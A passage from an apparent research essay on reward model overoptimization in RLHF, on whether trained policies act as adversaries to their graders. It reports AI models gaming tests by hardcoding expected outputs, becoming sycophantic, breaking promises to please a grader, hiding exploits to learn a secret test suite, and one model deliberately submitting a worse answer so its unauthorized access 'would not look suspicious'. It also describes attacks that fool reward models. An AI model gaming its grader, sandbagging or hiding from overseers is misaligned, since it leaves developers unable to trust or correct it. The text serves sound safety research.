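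If the starting policy never gave B, the update would be zero. The update can also be zero by chance. A batch of 64 answers has about a 53% chance of containing no B, and if the baseline is the batch's average score, every answer in such a batch scores exactly the average and the policy doesn't change. A white-box attacker doesn't depend on the policy sampling B, because it can follow the reward model's gradient to text that the policy has never written.

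With a KL penalty, training to the optimum makes B about 7% of the answers at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. This happens even though the policy is just two logits, which can't represent the reward model or a plan to fool it. If we call B an adversarial example, then training can find adversarial examples without an adversarial policy.

The KL penalty does little to stop B because the starting model gave B fairly often. Switching completely to an answer with starting probability p creates a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 4.6 for B and 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion answer. The penalty should therefore be better at preventing very strange answers than mildly bad ones that the starting model already gives sometimes.

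### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) derive an exception to this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an error. The result depends on how often extremely large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

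One way to raise the average score by at least 10 is to leave most answers alone and raise the share that score above some high threshold t to 10/t. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy depends on how rare those answers were at the start. The following figures are for two invented distributions.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL divergence if the starting chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if the starting chance is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
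|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same improvement in score requires almost no change from the starting model as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some policy has as high an average score as we like while staying as close as we like to the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from large errors and the true reward is light-tailed, that policy's answers are on average no better than the starting model's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

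If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

The heavy-tailed result shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training will reach it. In the last row of the table, the answers above the threshold start with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵. An ordinary run would practically never sample one, so the optimizer would have nothing to reinforce unless scores rose along the way to those answers. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on training dynamics.

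They then checked whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model scores that looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. But a sample gives little evidence about extremes, so they also ran a white-box attack, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to choose token replacements. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output.

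That sequence would be almost useless to a policy under a KL penalty. Its probability under the chat model was about 10⁻⁵⁸², so no training run would sample it by chance. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise its average score by only about 0.02. For the same divergence, a policy could produce only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary outputs, which Kwa and colleagues say would raise the score far more. A gradient attack can evidently find inputs that a policy in ordinary training would not sample and would gain little from using.

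Kwa and colleagues don't rule out heavy tails, since their attack covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If reward models are light-tailed, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that error and quality are not independent, as when the features that raise an undeserved score also make an answer worse. The padded answer is an example that doesn't require an enormous error.

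### Training a policy to attack

Adv-RM, the deliberate attack in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, comes from a team at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. It needs a target reward model, with score R₁, and a second reward model, with score R₂. The attacking policy earns:

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt

R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C makes the second case always worse than the first. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so once an answer has an above-average score from the target, the policy gains mostly by getting a low score from the second model, which stands in for true quality. Ordinary RLHF has no term that rewards a low score from a second model, so the policy gains nothing from an answer being bad.

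For comparison, the team ran ordinary RLHF for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. An attack counted as a success if an answer's score was above average on the target reward model but at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold reward. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while the overoptimized RLHF policy succeeded on 1.3%. Its answers were often still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

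The team then attacked three reward models that developers use. Here an attack succeeded if the reward model ranked an answer above an alternative that human judges considered better. The judges rated 50 samples for each method.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Overlong ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

About a fifth of the answers from ordinary training fooled the target in this sense, but the deliberate attack was far more successful and its answers were stranger. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation.

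Both the attack and the comparison run train a policy on scores, so the gap comes mainly from what the scores reward. When the second model's score got no extra weight, the push toward bad answers was weaker, and the attack's success rate on the stricter test was only 16%. Training that only rewards high scores is therefore a weak way to look for a reward model's worst errors.

A second model is not essential, though. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking policy on the target's scores alone, the same signal ordinary RLHF uses. Their two changes were to switch off the KL penalty and to use a fixed code to swap each token for another before the text reached the reward model. The policy could therefore write fluent text while the reward model received gibberish.

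The main target was a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. At the start, only 1.1% of the coded answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. After training, all 800 did, averaging 43.8 against GPT-5's 17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5, so the search had found particular nonsense that the reward model scored very highly, and nonsense in general did not score well.

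Each update used 512 scores, so this training run would collect more than 1,000 in two updates. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An ordinary training run also collects plenty of scores, but it avoids such gibberish mainly because it starts from a model that writes fluent text and a KL penalty keeps it close to that model.

### A Hacker and an Auditor

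Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, made a smaller change to ordinary RLHF. They trained a policy called the Hacker against a reward model whose weights they had frozen. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good rather than an exploit. The Hacker's objective is:

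r(x, y) + λ log A − β × KL divergence

If λ is zero, this is ordinary RLHF. The middle term penalizes answers the Auditor rates as suspicious, and the two networks train against each other. The Hacker's objective is less adversarial than its name suggests, because the Hacker gets no extra reward for a bad answer, and an excellent answer would score well on all three terms.

Beigi and colleagues counted sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons a correct answer because a user disagrees, and coding tasks where the model gamed the tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code. Their results for ordinary training of Llama-2-7B can usefully be compared with those for a Hacker that started from the same rates and trained on sycophancy, answer length and coding together.

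| Behavior | Starting model | Ordinary RLHF with KL penalty | Hacker | Ordinary RLHF without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36% | 58% | 69% | 72% |
| Gaming the tests | 4% | 48% | 60% | 61% |

The Hacker falls between the two ordinary runs. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because having to get past the Auditor may have limited the Hacker. Ordinary training still came much closer to the deliberate search here than in the Adv-RM tests.

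This is probably because the studies counted different failures. Sycophantic answers are fluent and the starting model already gave them often, so an optimizer had plenty of examples to reinforce. Gaming the tests was rarer, at 4%, but still more common than answer B in the invented case. An ordinary policy seldom writes an answer with nonsense in the middle. Ordinary training is good at finding errors close to what the policy already writes, while a dedicated attack is better at finding those further away.

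Selection on a reward model's errors doesn't easily explain everything the Hacker did. When Beigi and colleagues trained it only on coding tasks, its sycophancy rate rose from 36% to 59%, although its reward did not cover sycophancy. Something it learned from coding had carried over, but we can't tell from these rates whether it was a broad habit or knowledge of how graders behave.

### Transfer, small edits and disagreement

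An overrated answer from ordinary RLHF could reflect a narrow fault in one reward model or a bias that many reward models share. To help tell these apart, researchers could test whether other reward models also overrate the answer, whether its score stays high after small edits, and whether independently trained reward models disagree about it. A narrow fault would look more like the pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues described.

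Transfer alone can't decide whether something is an adversarial example, because accepted examples vary so much in how well they transfer. The photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected fooled every family of classifier they tested. When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, a smaller network of the same type misclassified 20% of them. The larger network misclassified 7% of the digits altered to fool the smaller one. Random noise slightly stronger than these alterations caused no errors in either network.

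Adv-RM's attacks transferred even less. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other, so they seem to have exploited faults specific to each target. By contrast, if labelers usually preferred longer answers, any reward model trained on their choices could learn to overrate length, and padding that raised an answer's score on one such model would probably raise it on the others.

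Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary training and deliberate attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses. When the Adv-RM team added successful attacks to a reward model's training data, ordinary RLHF kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly reports better policies that drift less from their starting point. If the attacks had found only odd outputs that ordinary policies never produce, training on them should not have helped so much.

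Small edits can show how narrow a reward model's error is. In another version of their attack, Zhang and colleagues cut the last eighth from gibberish answers of 2,048 tokens, and the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. The high score depended on almost the whole sequence, as we would expect of a narrow error. If a reward model generally gives longer answers higher scores, removing a sentence from a padded answer should lower its score only a little. If the score fell sharply instead, the answer would look much more like a classic adversarial example.

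The Adv-RM team also tested whether small edits to ordinary answers could fool the reward model, using a program that swaps words for synonyms. On the synthetic test, 19% of the attacks made the reward model prefer an answer with a lower gold score, so reward models are somewhat sensitive to wording. But none of the attacks met the stricter standard of a high proxy score and a very low gold score. These were deliberate attacks, and we would need to make the same edits to answers from ordinary training to know how fragile those answers' scores are.

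Disagreement is easier to measure, because a developer can train two reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The Adv-RM paper did this and compared the models' disagreement with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on answers from the starting policy, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality there, and −0.70 on answers from the attacking policy. The second figure is partly a product of the method, which rewards the policy for finding answers that the target model scores highly and the other model doesn't. It shows that disagreement can expose this sort of attack, but an ordinary policy gets no reward for making reward models disagree.

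Beigi and colleagues argue that checking for disagreement between reward models misses many ordinary exploits, because models trained on the same data share its biases. Their results with an ensemble, which averages the scores of several independently trained reward models, are consistent with this. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training without a KL penalty raised sycophancy from 34% to 68% and gaming of the tests from 4% to 57%. With the ensemble, the figures were 50% and 41%. Averaging should reduce errors peculiar to one reward model, so the improvement suggests that the policy had been exploiting some errors of that kind. The remaining exploitation may come from errors that all the reward models had learned. If they all overrate the same flattering answer, disagreement won't reveal the mistake, and the developer will need new human judgments to find it.

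## Does the trained policy have a model of its grader?

Training can find a reward model's errors even when the policy has only two adjustable numbers. A language model can hold much more information, including a description of whatever scores it. On what we can call the conditional view, the trained policy starts out as a product of selection and becomes an adversary if it comes to represent its grader and uses that knowledge for ends its developers don't share. Gao and colleagues leaned toward this view in 2022, when they expected that later systems might manipulate a proxy.

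The view sets four conditions, which are easiest to see in a policy that pads its answers.

| Condition | When a padding policy meets it |
|---|---|
| It has information about its grader | Something in its weights or its prompt indicates that the grader likes long answers |
| The information influences its behavior | Its answers would change if it lost the information |
| Its behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change | It would stop padding if it learned that the grader prefers short answers |
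| Its aim departs from the developers' | It pads even when it has good evidence that the developers want short answers |

A policy can meet any of these conditions without meeting the ones below it. For example, knowing that its work will be graded might make a policy more careful in general, regardless of what the grader rewards. Or a policy might follow its grader closely because it treats the grader as a good guide to what the developers want. "Belief" here means only information that the policy uses as if it were true.

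### Which part of the training loop adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

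Their simplest example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips on ice and ends up on the side it didn't choose. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, going right works only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

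The mouse has to learn about the change before it settles on a policy. A thermostat can't do this. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will carry on as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is likewise an agent, but the learned policy generally isn't, because its weights are frozen.

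We can apply this test to the invented case from earlier, with β at 0.2. Training makes the padded answer 60% of the output. If the developer swaps the two answers' scores before training, the padded answer falls to about 0.007%. If the developer swaps them after training and leaves the weights alone, the policy still pads 60% of the time. So the policy and the optimizer together form the system that responds to the reward model.

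Another example from Kenton and colleagues is closer to RLHF. A recommendation system picks content to maximize clicks, as predicted by a model of its users. Tom Everitt, a co-author, had judged this design safe in earlier work with other colleagues because the system doesn't optimize for the users' actual clicks. But if the user model learned from past clicks, a change in how content influences people would change the model's predictions, and therefore the system's policy. They conclude that such a system can influence people in a goal-directed way.

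The same reasoning seems to apply to a reward model trained on labelers' comparisons. If labelers stopped being swayed by a confident tone, their new comparisons would produce a different reward model and then a different policy. The whole loop adapts to what sways labelers, even if the policy contains no information about them.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes this approach because the verdict can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. A system may count as containing an agent only if the diagram has separate variables for the system's mechanisms. The paper also objects to a yes-or-no notion of agency and proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness. Such a measure seems better suited to a policy that follows its grader on some tasks and ignores it on others.

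A frozen language model also differs from a thermostat because it can read. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to inform about a change because we can tell them, and we can tell a language model too. If we write in its prompt that the grader now rewards short answers, and it shortens its answers, it has adapted without any change to its weights. So the general verdict on frozen policies may not hold for language models, which are the policies that matter most here.

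### Shaped by reward or aiming at it

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that rewarding a policy for high scores usually doesn't make high scores its goal, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. A robot rewarded for picking up trash may develop routines for recognizing trash and putting it away, and these routines need not refer to reward.

Turner contrasts two agents that are both supposed to make diamonds. One values diamonds, and the other wants high marks from an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. The first agent has a reason to reject a plan that would fool the evaluator into giving a high estimate but would produce few diamonds. The second has a reason to adopt that plan and look for others like it, so only the second seeks its grader's errors. Turner's argument is about how an agent makes decisions, and does not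 establish which kind of agent a given training method will produce.

Critics doubt that an agent with values of its own would be much safer. Its developers still have to instill the right values, and they may make mistakes. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for them, they may get an agent that values pictures and pursues them just as hard. Even an agent that does value diamonds might think of a cheaper way to make them that leaves impurities, and would then have to decide whether the result still counts as a diamond. Its search for efficiency would test its own concept of a diamond, much as a policy's search tests a reward model.

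Turner replies that values, unlike a grader under attack, don't have to be perfect, because a sensible agent considers only a few plans and avoids ways of thinking likely to mislead it. The critics answer that people think like this too, but still talk themselves into destructive ideologies.

The distinction matters for deciding whether a policy is an adversary, even though the critics are probably right that slightly wrong values can do as much harm as a slightly wrong grader. An agent that values pictures of diamonds isn't looking for errors in its grader. If it learned that the grader could now tell pictures from real diamonds, it would keep making pictures until further training changed its values, whereas an agent that wanted high marks would switch to real diamonds at once.

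### Signs that models represent their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews evidence that recent models represent their graders. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior.

Some of the evidence comes from models' written reasoning. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from OpenAI's o3. On tasks meant to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of the actions must have come without written reasoning about a grader.

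In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is. But it does show a policy with fixed weights using information it had just read about a grader.

Other models have sought information about their grader. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a secret test suite. It chose those submissions to learn about its target, as an attacker would, whereas an ordinary optimizer submits whatever the policy currently writes.

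Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." Simple selection for high scores would favor the perfect solution. The model gave up some of its score to avoid being caught, which requires some expectation about who might look at the result and what they would conclude.

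Using a monitor that reads Opus 4.8's internal activations, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. This shows that the information was present in the activations, but not that the model used it.

Simple classifiers trained on Claude Fable 5's activations showed that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. So the representation influenced the model's behavior and apparently helped it score well.

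Most of the graders in these examples are test suites, answer keys or scripts, not reward models trained on human comparisons. A coding agent can sometimes open the file that will grade its work, whereas a policy in ordinary RLHF would have to infer what its reward model scores highly from how training had changed it, or from text about reward models.

Marks and colleagues come closest to the RLHF case in their 2025 paper on auditing language models for hidden objectives. According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks's team trained models on documents written to give them beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then generalized to act on those beliefs. This suggests that a policy can turn a general description of reward models into behavior. But the researchers supplied the description, so we can't conclude that policies usually work one out for themselves.

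### Reversing a policy's beliefs

To tell whether a policy pads its answers out of habit or to raise its score, we need to change what it believes about its grader. We could state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to do what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. It would look loyal to users even though it was trying to please a grader.

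Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, describing a world in which a grader prefers one style of code. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on this preference, so the model couldn't copy that behavior from them.

The researchers' first attempts failed because models inferred one authority's preferences from another's. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style even though it had no particular aim of following the law. A model trying to help users could similarly copy its grader's preferences because it assumed that users shared them.

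The solution was to set two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents said that the grader preferred a feature f and a rival authority preferred the opposite. In a second copy, they said the reverse. The basic measure is:

R(grader wants f, rival wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, rival wants f)

R is the rate at which the model's code has the feature. If the difference is positive, the model's code follows the grader's preference. The researchers mostly reported the difference on a log-odds scale, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

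The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The features were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. With three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies.

Before using the method on o3, the researchers tested it on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model had already favored the grader, and the researchers think their training hadn't fully overcome this.

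They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever rival they used. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents.

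A second experiment replaced the matters of taste with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
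| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference between the checkpoints on a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, after which it kept its promise about 90% of the time. This pattern would make sense if training had already led it to expect a grader that rewarded finished tasks.

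The method also detected a difference between models that cheat and models that don't. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On one style feature, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points in the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had evidently learned something broader about satisfying graders than a narrow trick such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped.

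The same kind of test could help explain why Beigi and colleagues' Hacker became more sycophantic after training only on coding tasks. If the Hacker learned to please graders, it should become less sycophantic when it believes its grader dislikes flattery.

This is good evidence that some policies adjust to what they believe about their graders, but the finding that training increases the tendency comes from one run of one model family. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model can be hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to get the documents and training right. Olmo may not seek reward, or the method may not have worked on it. Either way, we shouldn't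 assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning comes to follow its grader.

### Why training might favor reward-seeking

A policy doesn't need to want reward for training to make it reward-seeking. Selection can spread a way of reasoning just as it spreads padding. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population, gives the change that selection causes:

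change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the factor by which selection multiplies each answer's weight before the total is scaled back to 100%. In the invented case with β at 1, the formula shows padding rising by 1.7 percentage points, from 1% to the 2.7% found earlier. The formula would work the same way if the trait were reasoning about the grader.

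*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on a small artificial policy. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation matched these changes very closely. If no action had the trait at the start, selection couldn't change how common it was.

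So reasoning about graders could become more common during training without helping a policy score well. It might tend to occur in answers that are good for another reason, such as longer reasoning. The experiment on Claude Fable 5 is more informative than a count of how often a model mentions graders, because interfering with the representation lowered the reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Much of the debate about why models become misaligned has relied on qualitative arguments, which researchers could test with measurements like these.

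One such argument is that reward-seeking earns reward in many environments, while most tricks work in only a few. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model of training. With varied enough training, reward-seeking reasoning came to dominate even when it was unlikely at the start, though the less likely it was, the more variety it needed.

A simpler invented example shows why. Suppose each environment has its own trick for earning reward, while reasoning about the grader works in every environment but starts with 1/10,000 of the weight of any one trick. Each time a trick or reasoning about the grader earns reward, its weight doubles. Training totals 20 doublings however many environments there are, divided equally among them.

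| Environments | Doublings for each trick | Doublings for grader reasoning | Weight of grader reasoning relative to one trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 26 |

The trick keeps its full advantage over reasoning about the grader when there is only one environment, because both strategies earn reward equally often. With ten environments, reasoning about the grader overtakes every trick, even though it is no more useful in any single environment than before.

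The example assumes that reasoning about the grader always works, and that no honest strategy works equally well everywhere. Doing what the developers intended might work equally well if graders reliably rewarded it. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking probably spreads when the reward depends only on results, and that developers could partly counter this by rewarding models for staying on task. That could help, but developers would need a grader that checks whether a model is on task, and a policy could learn to satisfy that grader too.

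### What a reward-seeking policy wants

A policy may follow its grader closely without having a goal that conflicts with its developers'. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned policy will behave the same way. The promise experiment separated the two by telling the model that the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise and broke it.

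On the conditional view, the policy acted as an adversary in that case. It represented the grader, used that representation to choose its action, and did something despite good evidence that its developers didn't want it. But the researchers had planted the conflict between the grader and the developers' wishes, and a policy in ordinary RLHF would have to detect such a conflict on its own. The policy also seems to have sought the grader's approval, which sometimes coincides with good behavior. The same tendency led the checkpoint to keep its promise when the grader rewarded honesty.

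The strict reading of the Goodhart taxonomy gives a different answer, because it requires the agent to have its own goal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, in which a policy wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which it wants approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. A terminal reward-seeker pursues the developer's metric, so the strict reading excludes it. An instrumental reward-seeker has a separate goal and would count if it caused the metric to break down. Their method can't distinguish the two, since both follow the grader whenever they believe it is watching.

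Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seekers are plausible, so are policies with closely related motivations. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current task. Another policy might want training to preserve it and seek a high score only as a means to that. Both might pad an answer if the reward model gives padded answers higher scores, but they could behave differently if a high score would lead the developers to retrain them.

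Current models may not have goals as definite as any of these. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that, to score well, AI systems routinely write expected test results into their code, train on test data and play down problems. It calls this misalignment "somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles a drive to perform well in training and evaluations. A policy may also rely on habits that please users in ordinary conversation, but reason about its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training. It would then meet the conditions for being an adversary only on some tasks.

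## Which safety arguments depend on the label

A developer who only wants to stop padded answers may not care whether the policy pads them on purpose. The padding is visible, and a better reward model or a shorter training run could reduce it either way. The label "adversary" matters more when the developer has to predict a failure that hasn't happened yet, choose a defense, decide how many human judgments are enough, or explain who was at fault.

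### Extrapolating the curves

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization partly so that developers could predict how hard they can safely optimize against a reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3 in their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d). Gold reward then peaks at about 3.1, when d is about 10.3. A developer who has measured the curve only up to d = 5 could estimate α and β from those measurements and plan to stop before the peak.

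This plan assumes that the rest of the training run will resemble the first part. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating from their scaling laws, which they warn may break down once policies can manipulate the proxy. They say adversarial Goodhart might bring "phase changes" that break the trends.

A strategic policy could cause such a break. Suppose that cheating on a task gains the policy 1 point if nobody notices and loses it 9 if somebody does. If the policy weighs these outcomes, it will cheat only when it expects a less than 10% chance of getting caught. Suppose also that training makes it better at hiding, so that this chance falls from 40% to 30%, then 20%, then 5%. The developer sees no cheating at the first three stages and constant cheating at the fourth. The early measurements give no warning because the policy's skill at hiding doesn't affect gold reward until the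 chance drops below 10%.

A habit is easier to catch early than a strategy. If a policy cheats 1% of the time for no particular reason, the developer can find the cheating by reading enough answers and watch the rate rise. But a habit can spread abruptly, as the padded answer did in the invented case, so a sudden change is not evidence of a strategy.

Extrapolation is safest for best-of-n with a frozen model, though it can still go wrong. If a bad answer has probability q and outscores everything else, best-of-n selects it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 100,000, this probability is 1% at n = 1,000, about 45% at n = 60,000 and 95% at n = 300,000. It rises smoothly, but a developer who fitted a curve using values of n up to 1,000 would hardly notice the bad answer. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000 from such a range, so any failure of this kind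 was too small to make their forecast wrong.

A strategic policy could also make the measurements misleading. If it recognized the test prompts and answered them well, measured gold reward would keep rising smoothly while answers to real users got worse. More data from the same tests wouldn't help, so the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that change the information the policy is given about its grader.

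### Matching the defense to the failure

Garrabrant described the four mechanisms in 2017 and suggested defenses against each. For regressional Goodhart, you can use a second proxy with independent errors to estimate how much the best option's score overstates its quality. For extremal Goodhart, you can avoid the most extreme scores through regularization, such as a KL penalty, or through quantilization, which picks at random from a top slice of the options instead of taking the best one.

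Keeping the proxy secret, as Garrabrant suggests for adversaries, does little in ordinary RLHF because training needs only the reward model's scores. Secrecy becomes useful if the policy can act on information about its grader. A developer might then keep test files where a coding agent can't open them, or remove descriptions of the grader from the training data. These precautions wouldn't help with a policy that has simply learned to pad its answers.

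Garrabrant's other idea for handling adversaries shows how much harm a wrong diagnosis could do. Suppose your complicated goal includes going to Mars, and you search for a plan that is likely to get you there. An adversary in the search might offer a plan that builds a superintelligence, which takes you to Mars and also kills you. You could instead search extremely hard for the fastest way to Mars. Any plan that also served the adversary's purposes would probably be slower, so the search would reject it. Garrabrant stresses that this is not a good approach, because the fastest trip might involve acceleration that no human could survive.

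A possible defense against an adversary is to optimize harder, while the defense against extremal Goodhart is to optimize less. This conflict can arise in RLHF. Suppose a policy tends to recommend a certain brand, and each recommendation lowers an answer's score by 0.1. At the optimum under a KL penalty with β at 1, training reduces the odds of a recommendation by only about 10%. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces them by a factor of about 22,000, but the policy in the invented case would then give the padded answer almost every time. A developer who wrongly suspected a hidden aim and optimized harder to remove it would make ordinary overoptimization worse.

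In adversarial training, developers find inputs that fool a model and add them to its training data. They can do this for a reward model without knowing whether a policy intends to exploit it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* used the method to make ordinary RLHF more stable, even though the policies weren't trying to attack anything. If a reward model stops overrating padding, a policy can't gain by padding its answers, whether or not it is scheming.

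The policy's motive affects how long the protection lasts. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending Go programs against adversarial strategies. The defenses worked against known adversaries, but the team then found qualitatively new ones that beat them. An attacker can keep looking for errors after each repair. An ordinary RLHF run ends at some point, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, so the policy may never reach the errors that remain. A policy that reasoned about its grader could search further for them, including after training ended if it still faced graders.

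Developers also shouldn't expect to remove every error. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that a decade of work has brought only slow progress even on toy problems, such as resisting tiny changes to an input. In its view, the problems raised by language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

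Another defense is to retrain the reward model on fresh human comparisons, so that labelers can correct the errors that the last round exploited. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round covers d/k, and adding up the gains gives:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

If the policy moves the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, gold reward rises by an extra βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 5, one round raises gold reward by about 2.6, and four rounds raise it by about 4.7. Each round stops while gold reward is still rising steeply, and the next starts with a corrected reward model.

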